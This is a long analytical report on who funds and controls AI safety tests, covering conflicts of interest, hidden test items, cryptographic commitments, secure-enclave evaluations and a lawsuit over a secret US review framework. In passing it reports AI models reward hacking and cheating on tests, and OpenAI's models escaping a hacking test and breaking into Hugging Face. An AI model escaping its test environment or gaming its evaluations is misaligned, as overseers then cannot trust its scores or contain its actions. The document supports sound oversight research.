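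Gray Swan also has a tie to OpenAI through Zico Kolter, its co-founder and chief scientist, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward-hacking rate on the tracker, at 0.8%. Anthropic's models also did well on that test, and nothing suggests that Kolter's position affected the scores, but readers comparing OpenAI with its rivals would still want to know about his board seat.

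According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, so Nvidia should not be able to block a bad score. The funding arrangement is less reassuring, because Gray Swan earns its income from developers and so still uses their money to pay for the tracker.

A partner might also influence the choice of items, even if the custodian has editorial control. Suppose two models take a safeguard test with a pass mark of 80%. Model A refuses 90% of direct requests for dangerous help and 70% of requests spread over a long conversation. Model B does the reverse. If the test has equal numbers of each, both models score 80% and pass. If 60% of the items are direct requests, A scores 82% and B scores 78%, so B fails even though every item is sound and marked correctly. A custodian that designed the test with A's developer could easily end up with the second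 mix, because the developer's staff would suggest the attacks they knew best and would already have trained their model against many of them.

A promise to publish every result has a similar loophole, because it covers only the tests that the custodian ran. The tracker lists 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A gap like that can have many innocent causes, such as a test that doesn't suit a model or one that the staff haven't had time to run. But a custodian could also protect a client by postponing a test that the client was likely to fail. Publishing a schedule in advance, with a reason for every omission, would make this much harder. Developers can be selective too, as Meta reportedly was on Chatbot Arena.

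### Why custodians take developers' money

Custodians reply that there would be few good tests without developers' money and access. Writing hundreds of research-level mathematics problems, or checking thousands of questions on hazardous biology, takes experts a lot of time. Few grant-makers pay for this work on the scale that AI companies can.

The access that companies give evaluators is even harder to replace. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It says it therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says outside assessments help validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to see much more confidential information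 than they do now. They define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which nobody yet knows how to reach. Some of these researchers work for organisations that would carry out the audits, and so stand to gain from more demand for them.

The reply is a good argument against banning developer funding outright. In the FrontierMath case, though, it does not justify not telling the mathematicians who was paying them or letting OpenAI see the solutions. Epoch needed someone to pay the mathematicians, but the problems would have been just as good without either practice.

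### Disclosing who pays

Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement", and Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial relationships. Disclosure would have helped most with FrontierMath. The mathematicians could have decided whether to write problems for OpenAI, and anyone reading about o3's 25% score in December would have known that OpenAI had paid for the test.

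Disclosure would have helped less in the other two cases, where much of the information was already public. Scale named its customers on its website, and Gray Swan has announced its work with Nvidia. Readers knew about the conflicts but couldn't tell whether they had affected the scores.

Naming funders is a weak form of disclosure. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticize a UN panel for naming its donors without giving amounts or conditions. They say that naming donors is different from managing their influence, but that the omission is not evidence that donors control the panel. A custodian should disclose each developer's share of its income, who owns the test items, which developers have seen them and when, and whether anyone can delay or block a result. For FrontierMath, ownership and access mattered more than the amount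 of money. Gray Swan's tracker now credits Meta on its reward-hacking test, and a useful credit would specify whether Meta supplied money, scenarios or something else.

### Items the funder cannot see

A custodian can accept a developer's funding and still withhold part of the test from that developer. If Epoch had withheld some problems from OpenAI before December 2024 and run o3 on them itself, it could have checked OpenAI's result within days.

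Fifty problems would have given only a rough check, because the standard error at a score of 25% is about 6 points. Epoch would probably have noticed if o3 had solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had seen and almost none of the others, but not if access had raised the score by 5 points. Giving OpenAI the questions also weakens the protection, even without the solutions, so the custodian should also withhold the questions, at least until the model takes the test.

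Hidden items would not solve Scale's problem, because in the experiment with two graders, the grader's preferences changed the result even though neither model had seen the test. Hidden items would help with the tests Gray Swan is developing with Nvidia if people with no connection to Nvidia wrote those items. Gray Swan could then report whether Nvidia's models did better on the shared part than on the hidden part.

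### Separating writers from runners

Another remedy is to have one organisation write the items and another run the test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that AI companies give their internal tests to outside organisations, which would keep the items private, run them on a wider range of models and publish the results.

The first o3 score would have been more useful if an outside organization had run the test, because it could have given every model the same prompts and computing time. This would not have changed who owned the problems or who had seen them. If a developer writes the items, the test may favor that developer's models even when someone else runs it. Using an outside organization also means that more people handle the items, which makes a leak more likely.

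At Scale, the important separation is between selling data and marking tests. Bansal and Maini compare it with the barriers that financial firms must keep between divisions with conflicting interests. Using different experts for the two jobs would remove the overlap that the experiment simulated, but both divisions would still report to the same managers, and Meta would still own almost half of the company. Independent markers from outside Scale would be a stronger safeguard. Gray Swan could ask another organisation to run any test that includes a Cygnet model.

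People also move between evaluators and AI companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before anyone moves from an auditor to an AI company or the reverse. Such a rule would have applied to Wang's move to Meta if it had covered companies that run leaderboards.

### Paying through a pooled fund

Suppose a custodian spends $2 million a year and one developer pays $1.2 million of it. If a harsh result drives that developer away, the custodian loses 60% of its budget. If six developers pay equal shares into a fund that pays the custodian, losing one cuts the budget by about 17%. If the law requires developers to pay, none of them can punish the custodian by withdrawing funding.

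In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit public companies. Compulsory fees, mostly from those companies, fund the board. Brundage and colleagues want a comparable body to oversee AI auditors. The money could also come from a group with a different interest. Car insurers, for example, fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crash tests, and they save money when cars protect people better.

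If a pooled fund had paid for FrontierMath, OpenAI would not have owned the problems, and Epoch would have had no single client asking it to keep quiet. The fund would have needed to bar contributors from seeing the problems, because otherwise six companies would have had early access instead of one.

Pooled payment would help much less with Scale or Gray Swan, because their conflicts of interest don't come from their leaderboards. Even if a neutral fund paid for all of Scale's testing, Scale could still want to sell training data to the developers it ranks. A fund works best for organisations that only do testing. It also has the same weakness as a consortium, because the developers paying into it would all prefer a lenient test. Whoever runs the fund therefore has to be free to choose a strict one.

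### Several custodians with separate pools

Several custodians can each write and keep their own test items for the same hazard, as is already happening with safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a separate ranking that FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, launched in July 2026, some months before Gray Swan launched its tracker.

A second custodian would have helped in all three cases. An independent set of hard mathematics problems would have shown whether o3's jump in score appeared only on a test that OpenAI owned. Another company's experts could have graded the models that Scale ranked, and FAR.AI could test the Cygnet version of Nemotron. Bansal and Maini could see the bias in their experiment only because they had two graders to compare. A third grader who had trained neither model would have given them a better idea of which of the first two was biased.

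Custodians will also disagree for innocent reasons. One may use harder attacks or define a dangerous answer more strictly. Truong and colleagues worry that as closed tests multiply, models will rank highly on one and poorly on another, and nobody will be able to explain why. Custodians could reduce the confusion by publishing their designs and exchanging a small sample of items under a confidentiality agreement. If Gray Swan's markers and FAR.AI's gave different verdicts on the same 100 answers, the two organisations could review those answers together to find out where they disagreed.

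The extra tests are expensive, because each custodian has to write, check and replace its own items. The custodians also have to be independent of one another. If the same developer is the largest customer of three custodians, all three have the same reason to be lenient, and their agreement would be weak evidence about whether the model is safe.

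## Checking a secret test without revealing it

An outsider who can't read a test may still want to check that the custodian fixed the test before the model took it, that the model named in the results is the one that took it, that the custodian computed the score as stated, and that the items are good. Cryptography and special hardware can help a great deal with the first three checks, but someone has to read the items to judge their quality.

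In the earlier example, an agency has 200 questions on computer intrusion and a release limit of 60%. A developer whose model scores 63% might suspect that the agency swapped in easier questions, tested the wrong version or used a faulty answer key. Evidence that resolves one of these suspicions may not resolve the others.

### Sealing the test in advance

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope that everyone can see but nobody can open or swap. It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to find two texts that give the same string.

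The agency could use one as follows:

1. It writes a record for each question, containing the question, the answer key and the marking guide. If it left out the key, it could change the right answer later.
2. It adds a long random number, called a salt, to each record.
3. It computes the hash of each salted record and publishes all 200 hashes. It does the same for the 60% limit and the rule for combining marks.
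4. It tests the model.
5. A random draw picks 30 of the questions. The agency publishes those records with their salts, and anyone can recompute the hashes and compare them with the published ones.

The salt prevents guessing. Without it, anyone could find a hidden limit by hashing every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and looking for a match. A developer that suspected a particular question was in the test could confirm it the same way.

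The agency must not control the draw, or it could open its 30 best questions. A public lottery held after step 3 would prevent this. The agency also needs to publish the hashes somewhere it can't edit or backdate them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a transparency log for similar records. Such a log is a public list that people can add to but can't rewrite unnoticed.

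A dishonest agency could still publish hashes for five tests and later report only the result it liked. It could also commit to 400 questions and count only the 200 that suited it. To prevent this, the agency has to specify in each commitment which model it is for and which questions count.

The hashes also can't show that the agency gave the model these questions, or that nobody leaked them to the developer beforehand. If the test ran through the developer's API, the developer can at least compare the revealed questions with its logs.

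### How much a sample of 30 reveals

The opened questions also give outsiders a glimpse of the test's quality. If a share *f* of the items is faulty and the agency opens *k* of them at random from a large pool, the chance that every opened item is sound is

(1 − f)^k

With 10% of the items faulty and 30 opened, this is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Rarer faults are much easier to miss.

| Share of items that are faulty | Chance of missing all faults, 30 opened | 60 opened | 100 opened |
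|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 55% | 37% |
| 5% | 21% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 4% | 0.2% | 0.003% |

A few faults can decide a close case. In the example, seven wrongly marked answers out of 200 were enough to fail a model that should have been cleared. Opening 30 of the 200 questions would miss all seven about 31% of the time.

The formula also holds only if readers recognise every faulty item they read. If they notice only half, a 10% fault rate is as hard to detect as a 5% rate would be for perfect readers, and the chance of missing every fault rises from 4% to 21%. In its first SWE-bench audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each task.

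The agency can't use the opened questions again. Replacing 30 multiple-choice questions like WMDP's would cost about $1,500, and replacing 30 of the long tasks in the earlier example would cost $45,000. A custodian that already rotates its items could save money by opening the ones it is about to retire, but it would have to choose which items to retire at random too, because otherwise it could retire its best items early and open those.

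Some hazard items will never be safe to make public. The agency could show those to a reviewer with security clearance, who would check them against the published hashes and report whether they match.

### Which model took the test

A commitment to a test does not check the model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer may have reason to submit one version for testing and sell another, because the changes that make a model useful to customers can also make it do worse on tests. To cheat on emissions tests, Volkswagen needed software to detect when a car was on a test machine, but an AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout, so it could switch versions by hand.

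Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID that reveals nothing about how the developer built that version. An ID is useful only if someone can check that it belongs to the version they have. The researchers discuss three ways to check this while protecting both sides' secrets.

One way to check a secret test without revealing it is to use a neutral intermediary that sees everything and passes on only what each side needs. NIST's programme for testing models on hidden datasets is close to this. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has promised not to let anyone train on the data. An intermediary requires no new technology, but both sides have to trust it, and Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist giving up control.

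Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. The two proposals that Bucknall and colleagues examined let the model owner see the whole audit, so they would protect the weights but expose the test. Schnabl and colleagues add that such proofs are orders of magnitude slower than protected hardware.

The remaining option is that hardware, the secure enclave.

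### How an enclave earns trust from a distance

Trask and colleagues explain how an enclave works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into a chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so if the company that owns the machine removed the memory, it would find only scrambled data.

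A remote user also needs to know what software is running inside. In a process called remote attestation, the system hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware to the test program, and the chip signs the list of hashes. The user compares the list with the hashes of the software they expect, and sends data only if they all match. The signed report must also include a fresh random number chosen by the user, so that nobody can reuse an old report.

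A matching hash is reassuring only if the user knows what the software does. Ideally, the source code is public and anyone who builds the program from it gets an identical copy with the same hash. Then even one honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the program and getting a different hash.

This protects one user from the owner of the machine, but a private AI test has two users with secrets to keep from each other. Both can read and approve the test program before it runs, then send in their encrypted data, knowing that the enclave will run only the approved program. However, a developer's code for running its model may also be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting the developer black out parts of the code, while software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list includes operations such as adding two arrays of numbers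 and excludes anything that can send data out of the enclave.

Enclaves still require trust, and Trask and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Users have to believe that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer won't collude against them, and that the manufacturer has kept its keys safe. Enclaves have also had security flaws. Schnabl and colleagues cite several attacks, including some that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

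### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that two outside organisations had tested one of its models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, inside an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes this as the first such test of a proprietary, frontier-class model. "Double-blind" means the evaluator can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the test.

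One evaluator was AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing. It used prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had ever processed. The other was Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Trask and colleagues describe the general procedure. One side rents the machine and starts the enclave. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special privilege. Each side requests the signed list of hashes and checks it. The two sides can exchange mock versions of the model or test, so that each can write code that works with the other's. They then upload their encrypted material, read each other's code and approve it. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides chose, and shuts down.

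According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the Gemini weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses. OpenMined makes PySyft, the software that coordinated the uploads and approvals. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the responses to the AILuminate prompts.

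This arrangement protects the participants' secrets better than it informs outsiders. AVERI's staff marked the decrypted responses themselves, so the attestation covers the running of the model, but outsiders have to trust the marking. Trask and colleagues also don't describe a way for outsiders to confirm that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google's customers use. Their paper doesn't report scores or the number of prompts.

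They acknowledge three weaknesses in the protection itself:

- Google's code for running the model included proprietary parts that would have taken too much engineering to replace. AVERI could not inspect all of the code, and the approved-list check could not cover it. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy, because the build uses private signing keys. The source code is open, though, and there are published hashes to compare against.
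- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

The uninspected code matters most because it handled the prompts in readable form. The approved list was supposed to show that this code could not send them anywhere. Google also owned the model, the cloud and the service that verified the enclave. The usual assumption that the cloud company has no reason to spy is much harder to justify when its own model is being tested.

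Even so, the pilot protected the prompts much better than an ordinary API, which sends them straight to the developer. In the pilot, Google would have had to plant code or tamper with the attestation to get them. The enclave therefore protects better against accidents than against a determined owner, though its protection against accidents is strong. Nothing suggests that Google tried to read the prompts.

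The people who ran the pilot also wrote the account of it. Of the 30 people who wrote the technical paper, 15 list Google as an employer, and the rest work for AVERI, Singapore's institute, OpenMined or MLCommons. They are open about the weaknesses, which counts in their favour, but there would be better evidence that the protection works if an unconnected security team tried to extract the prompts and failed.

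### The 2024 trial

The pilot grew out of a much smaller trial, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to run GPT-2, an old model with public weights, on five rows of a public biology dataset. Neither the model nor the data was secret, so the trial tested whether the organisations could work through the procedure together.

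The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Writing and approving the computation took the rest. According to the 2026 paper, legal agreements and code review were still a bigger obstacle than computing power two years later, and an Nvidia H100 enclave adds less than 5% computing overhead.

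The evaluator in the 2024 trial could see the model's full architecture, which a leading developer would not accept. But the trial was better designed than the pilot in one respect. It ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and Nvidia verified the enclave, so neither the model's provider nor the evaluator controlled the machine.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge designed a system to convince outsiders that a test result is genuine. An auditor and a regulator first agree on the test items and the scoring code. The auditor loads both into an enclave, the developer loads the encrypted model, and the enclave computes a single overall result. The enclave's chip then signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model and the test, and the enclave posts the statement to a public log.

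Customers can later use the model inside another enclave, which starts only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the model and its test result. This closes the two gaps in the 2026 pilot, because the scoring happens inside the enclave and customers can confirm that they are using the tested model.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models. They compressed a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to fit in the available memory and compared it with an uncompressed copy on an ordinary GPU.

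| | Enclave | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much and took about 110 times as long, mostly because it had no GPU. On similar processors, using the enclave about doubled the cost. A test of 600 questions at 500 tokens each would cost about $17 in the enclave, which any agency could afford, but it would take 45 hours instead of 25 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclave-capable GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

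The drop in accuracy is more worrying for a hazard test than the cost. Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to the compression and to a lower limit on how much text the model could handle at once. If a model had to score below 55% to be released, the compressed model would pass and the full model would fail. Their system can certify that one model is a compressed copy of another, but it can't show that the two are equally dangerous.

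Users of this prototype have to trust Amazon. An agency could reduce that dependence by running the same test on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that readers could rely on whichever one they trusted. But every extra enclave holds another copy of the weights and the test, and a flaw in any of them could leak both.

### Why someone still has to read the items

All of these methods can work as intended even when the test itself is bad. If an agency had used an enclave to run the SWE-bench task with the faulty `get_annotation` check, it would have obtained a signed, tamper-proof record that a working repair had failed. Hamin and Edelman make a related point about cheating, which they define as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its makers implemented it. A model that cheats in this way can earn a high score even though the software computed the score exactly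 as intended.

Reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement can find problems that no hash will reveal. They can solve the questions themselves, try alternative answers on the marking software, and check whether a test of practical troubleshooting mostly asks for textbook facts. They can also read transcripts of what the model did. Hamin and Edelman used several AI models to flag suspicious transcripts and list the numbers of the messages a person should check. They found unclear rules from cases where the AI reviewers disagreed, and recommend keeping the human verdicts to retest the system later.

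An enclave that releases only an overall score, like the one in Attestable Audits, would prevent this kind of review. An enclave could instead send encrypted transcripts only to the reviewer, much as AVERI received the responses in the pilot.

Two reviewers who work separately can also estimate how many faults they have both missed. Suppose the first finds 12 faulty questions among the 200, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught 8 of the first reviewer's 12, or two-thirds. If the second reviewer catches two-thirds of all faults, finding 10 implies a total of 15. Together the reviewers found 14, so about one fault probably remains. The agency could publish these numbers without revealing a question. The estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to spot, as a mistake about recent virology might be.

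Review is more useful when the agency combines it with the other methods. The reviewers could read all 200 questions before the test, have the agency correct the faulty ones, and then sign the list of hashes. If the enclave's signed statement contains the same hashes, a reader knows that the model's score of 63% came from the questions the reviewers approved. Without the hashes, the agency could show the reviewers one test and give the model another.

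The reader still has to trust the reviewers, who may have the same conflicts of interest as a custodian. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could approve evaluators that meet a standard. They see an early form of this in the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. They would also vary openness by subject, so that only tests that need secrecy, such as those involving national security, would depend entirely on approved insiders. Accreditation would help people who can't judge a virologist's competence, but they would then have to trust the accreditation body.

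### Hazard tests that enclaves can't yet hold

The methods work best for a fixed list of questions with short answers. The 2026 pilot ran on one H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of these chips just to hold the weights. Trask and colleagues plan to extend their method to linked groups of enclaves, but according to the report on the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between the chips could then leak information about the model.

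Long agent tasks are harder still. A model trying to break into a simulated network has to send commands to other machines, but the approved-list method depends on hidden code never sending anything out. The evaluator could put the whole network inside enclaves, but both sides would have to inspect and approve far more software. Any machine left outside would show its operator what the model was doing.

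Developers may also refuse to run agent tasks they can't watch, especially since OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could improve security, because a model that altered its own test environment would change the hashes, which would stop the enclave. But their procedure hashes software as it loads, so catching a change made during a task would require continuous checks.

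Hiding the method from the developer can also weaken a capability test. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who read the final report from an outside audit of one of the company's models and realised they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model than give developers more information about the test, even if evaluators sometimes have to rediscover what the developer already knows.

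Expert probing and human trials are even harder to check this way. An expert who probes a model by hand chooses each prompt after reading the last reply, so there is no list of prompts to hash beforehand. In a trial that compares people using an AI system with people using internet search, the participants must read the tasks and the model's advice, and can remember both. If the trial involves laboratory work, the result also depends on their bench work, which no chip can attest. The organisers could still publish a hash of the tasks, the number of participants and the planned analysis before the trial starts, and let an independent observer compare the laboratory records with that plan.

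## Whether a secret standard can be legitimate

Even if reviewers who had read every question confirmed that a secret test is accurate, a developer could still object that nobody should have to meet a standard they aren't allowed to read. Legal philosophers have argued about this objection for decades. Since September 2026 it has also been part of a lawsuit over the US government's framework for reviewing AI models.

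### Fuller's argument against secret rules

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, set out the best-known version of the argument that rules must be public in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He imagined a king called Rex who wrote a legal code, promised to decide every case by it, and kept it secret from everyone but his clerk. Rex's subjects complained that he was judging them by rules they could not look up. Fuller listed eight things a ruler has to do to make law at all, and one is to make the rules known. Others include making the rules clear and possible to obey, and ensuring that officials follow them.

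Applied to hazard tests, the argument goes like this:

1. Law governs people by giving them rules to follow.
2. People can't follow a rule if they can't find out what it says.
3. Outsiders can't tell whether officials are following a rule if they can't read it.
4. A government standard that determines whether a company may release a model works as a law for that company.
5. So a government that hides the standard is not governing by law, even if the standard is a good one.

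Fuller thought governments should publish statutes even though few people read them. He argued that other people copy the few who do, that the public can criticise a bad rule, and that officials can freely disregard a rule if nobody else knows what it says. The last reason applies strongly to hazard tests with a secret release limit.

H. L. A. Hart, who reviewed Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* in 1965, thought Fuller had explained how to make rules effective, which is different from making them moral. Hart pointed out that even poisoning has principles of good practice. If publicity is only a way to get people to obey, a secret test that makes developers more careful needs no further justification. Fuller thought that a government that announces its rules also assures people it will judge them by those rules, and that this is part of why they owe it obedience. A developer that spends months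 strengthening safeguards to meet an unknown limit has no such assurance.

### Dan-Cohen's two kinds of rule

Meir Dan-Cohen's *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984) gives the best reply to the second premise. He distinguished rules for how the public should behave from rules for how officials should decide cases. To show the difference, he imagined the public and the officials in separate soundproof rooms, each hearing only the rules meant for them.

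One of his main examples is duress, the defence that someone committed a crime because another person threatened them. If the public hears that duress is an excuse, some people may give in to threats they could have resisted. If judges never hear it, they will punish people who had no fair chance to resist. With soundproof rooms, the public would hear only "don't commit crimes", and judges would also hear "excuse people who acted under duress".

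A hazard standard can be divided into a conduct rule for developers and a decision rule for assessors. The conduct rule might be "do not release a model that can help a beginner break into a company's network unless you have strong safeguards". The decision rule might be "treat a model as able to do this if it answers 60% of these 200 questions correctly". A developer can obey the conduct rule without knowing the decision rule, so keeping the decision rule secret does not hide anything the developer had to follow.

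Unlike a hidden duress defence, which can only help the accused, hidden scoring can hurt a developer. If the 200 questions are a poor measure of whether a model can help a beginner, a developer could obey the conduct rule and still have to delay its product. Dan-Cohen also recognised that in real legal systems the public can find out how officials decide. People then start to treat the decision rule as a guide to conduct, which is why advocates of secrecy worry about leaks.

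His distinction also doesn't affect the third premise. Even if developers can behave well without knowing the decision rule, someone outside the agency must know it to check that the agency behaves well.

### Questions, a pass mark and a definition

Fuller and Dan-Cohen can both accept secret exam questions. A learner driver has to know the traffic rules but doesn't need the examiner's route in advance. Similarly, a developer needs to know that the agency tests for network intrusion, and at roughly what level of skill, but not which intrusions it will ask about. An independent reviewer can address the third premise by checking that the questions match the published design.

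Publishing the conduct rule does not make secret questions legitimate if the rule is so vague that only the questions give it a meaning. Suppose an agency announces that models must not have "dangerous cyber capabilities" and says nothing else. Its questions then define what counts as dangerous, so hiding them also hides what the rule requires.

Whether a secret pass mark is legitimate depends on how it is used. If scoring above the mark automatically restricts a release, the developer needs to know the mark to decide what to do. Suppose a developer's own tests suggest that its model will score about 55%. If the mark is 60%, it can release the model, but if the mark is 50%, it should spend the next two months on safeguards.

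A secret mark is easier to justify if officials use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. US tax law similarly lets the Internal Revenue Service withhold the standards it uses to select returns for audit if disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. The law that determines how much tax people owe is still public, and they can contest an auditor's bill.

A secret definition of who is covered is the hardest of the three to defend, because a company can't begin to comply with a rule if it can't tell whether the rule applies to it. If the definition is published, developers may stop just short of it, particularly if it depends on something easy to adjust, such as the amount of computing used in training. But if it depends instead on a model's hacking skills, a developer that keeps those skills just below a well-chosen limit has done what the government wanted.

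The government could also offer to tell each developer privately whether its model is covered. That gives the developer notice, but perhaps only after it has built the model. Competitors who suspect favouritism, and everyone else, still could not check whether the government treats similar models alike.

### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on AI and security. Section 3 gave a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, 60 days to complete two tasks, which Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* summarises.

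The first was to create a classified "benchmarking process" to assess how capable AI models are at hacking and other cyber tasks, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The second was to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other organisations got it, and help choose "trusted partners" who would receive it before the general public.

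The NSA's director makes the final decision about which models are covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this puts the decision with an intelligence agency, though a civilian body such as NIST could have made it. The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director, whose White House office coordinates cyber policy.

The order also says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. This weakens Fuller's fourth premise, because a company that can ignore a standard without penalty is not subject to a secret law.

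It is less clear how free companies are to refuse. According to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, the Commerce Department issued a directive to Anthropic ten days after the order. The directive led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. The department used an export-control power that the government had never before used to control access to an AI model, and lifted the controls on 30 June. The directive was separate from the framework, which did not yet exist. But a developer deciding in August whether to volunteer a model would have known that the government could restrict that model by other means.

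The administration finished the framework by the start of August. On 3 August, an unnamed White House official told Axios that the administration would not publish it and had no duty to "broadcast" something to everyone merely because it was unclassified. The next day, the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

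Outsiders know about the framework's contents through people briefed on those meetings. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) collects the press reports. The framework reportedly excludes open-source models and covers closed-source systems with advanced capabilities that could pose a risk to national security, but it does not clearly define "advanced capabilities" or the risk. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's employees would have restricted access. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

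If these reports are right, the framework would fail Fuller's requirement that rules be clear even if its definition is published, because developers could read the definition and still not know whether it covers their models.

### The lawsuit and the refusal

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent four agencies a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. It asked for the framework and for information on who was taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. The request also covered GOLD EAGLE, a related programme through which the government and companies share information about software vulnerabilities.

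The group sued on 1 September, after none of the agencies had produced any records. It asked the court to order the agencies to release the records or justify withholding them by the end of the month. It argued, among other things, that each new model passes through the review within weeks, so records released on the usual timetable would arrive too late to be useful.

Protect Democracy makes much the same argument about officials as Fuller did. It says that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify, and that a company left out of the trusted partners cannot find out why. The group also complains that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and independent evaluators published detailed accounts of what had gone wrong but could not tell whether the government's review tests for the same failure.

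The two sides narrowed the request in mid-September, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says that they reached an agreement that month. On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director nevertheless refused to release anything. The most detailed account of its letter is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an unsigned post on a blog about AI. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages:

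- A seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government said was its record on the legal authority for the programmes.
- 28 emails and letters to AI companies, totalling 46 pages, which identified trusted partners cleared for early access to a model.

The government listed no record of the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the refusal was lawful.

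### What is classified and what is only unpublished

The June order classified the benchmarking process but did not require the framework to be classified, and Protect Democracy did not ask for the benchmark or the threshold. The October letter makes it much harder to tell what is classified and what is not.

| Material | Status in the June order | Government's position on 30 October |
|---|---|---|
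| Benchmark and threshold | Classified process | Outside the request |
| Text of the framework | Not designated as classified | Withheld on grounds of national security, a cybersecurity law and internal deliberation |
| Emails about trusted partners | Not designated as classified | Withheld on grounds of national security, a cybersecurity law and commercial confidentiality |
| Draft order on legal authority | Written before the order | Withheld as internal deliberation or legal advice |

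The national security exemption in FOIA applies only to properly classified information. By using it, the government implied that at least part of the framework was classified, although its own official spoke of it as unclassified in August. The official may have been mistaken, or the government may have classified the document later, which US rules allow under certain conditions even after someone has requested it. The classified material may also be limited to a few passages. An agency must then normally release the rest, but according to the letter, no part can reasonably be separated out.

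The government's claim about internal deliberation can be challenged on different grounds. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that this exemption protects advice given before a decision but does not let agencies keep "secret law". A finished framework that officials apply to companies looks more like secret law than advice. The government could answer that a voluntary framework is not law. It also claims a separate privilege for communications with the president. To obtain the document, Protect Democracy would have to defeat every exemption claimed for it, and courts usually defer to the executive on national security.

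### The administration's reasons and its critics

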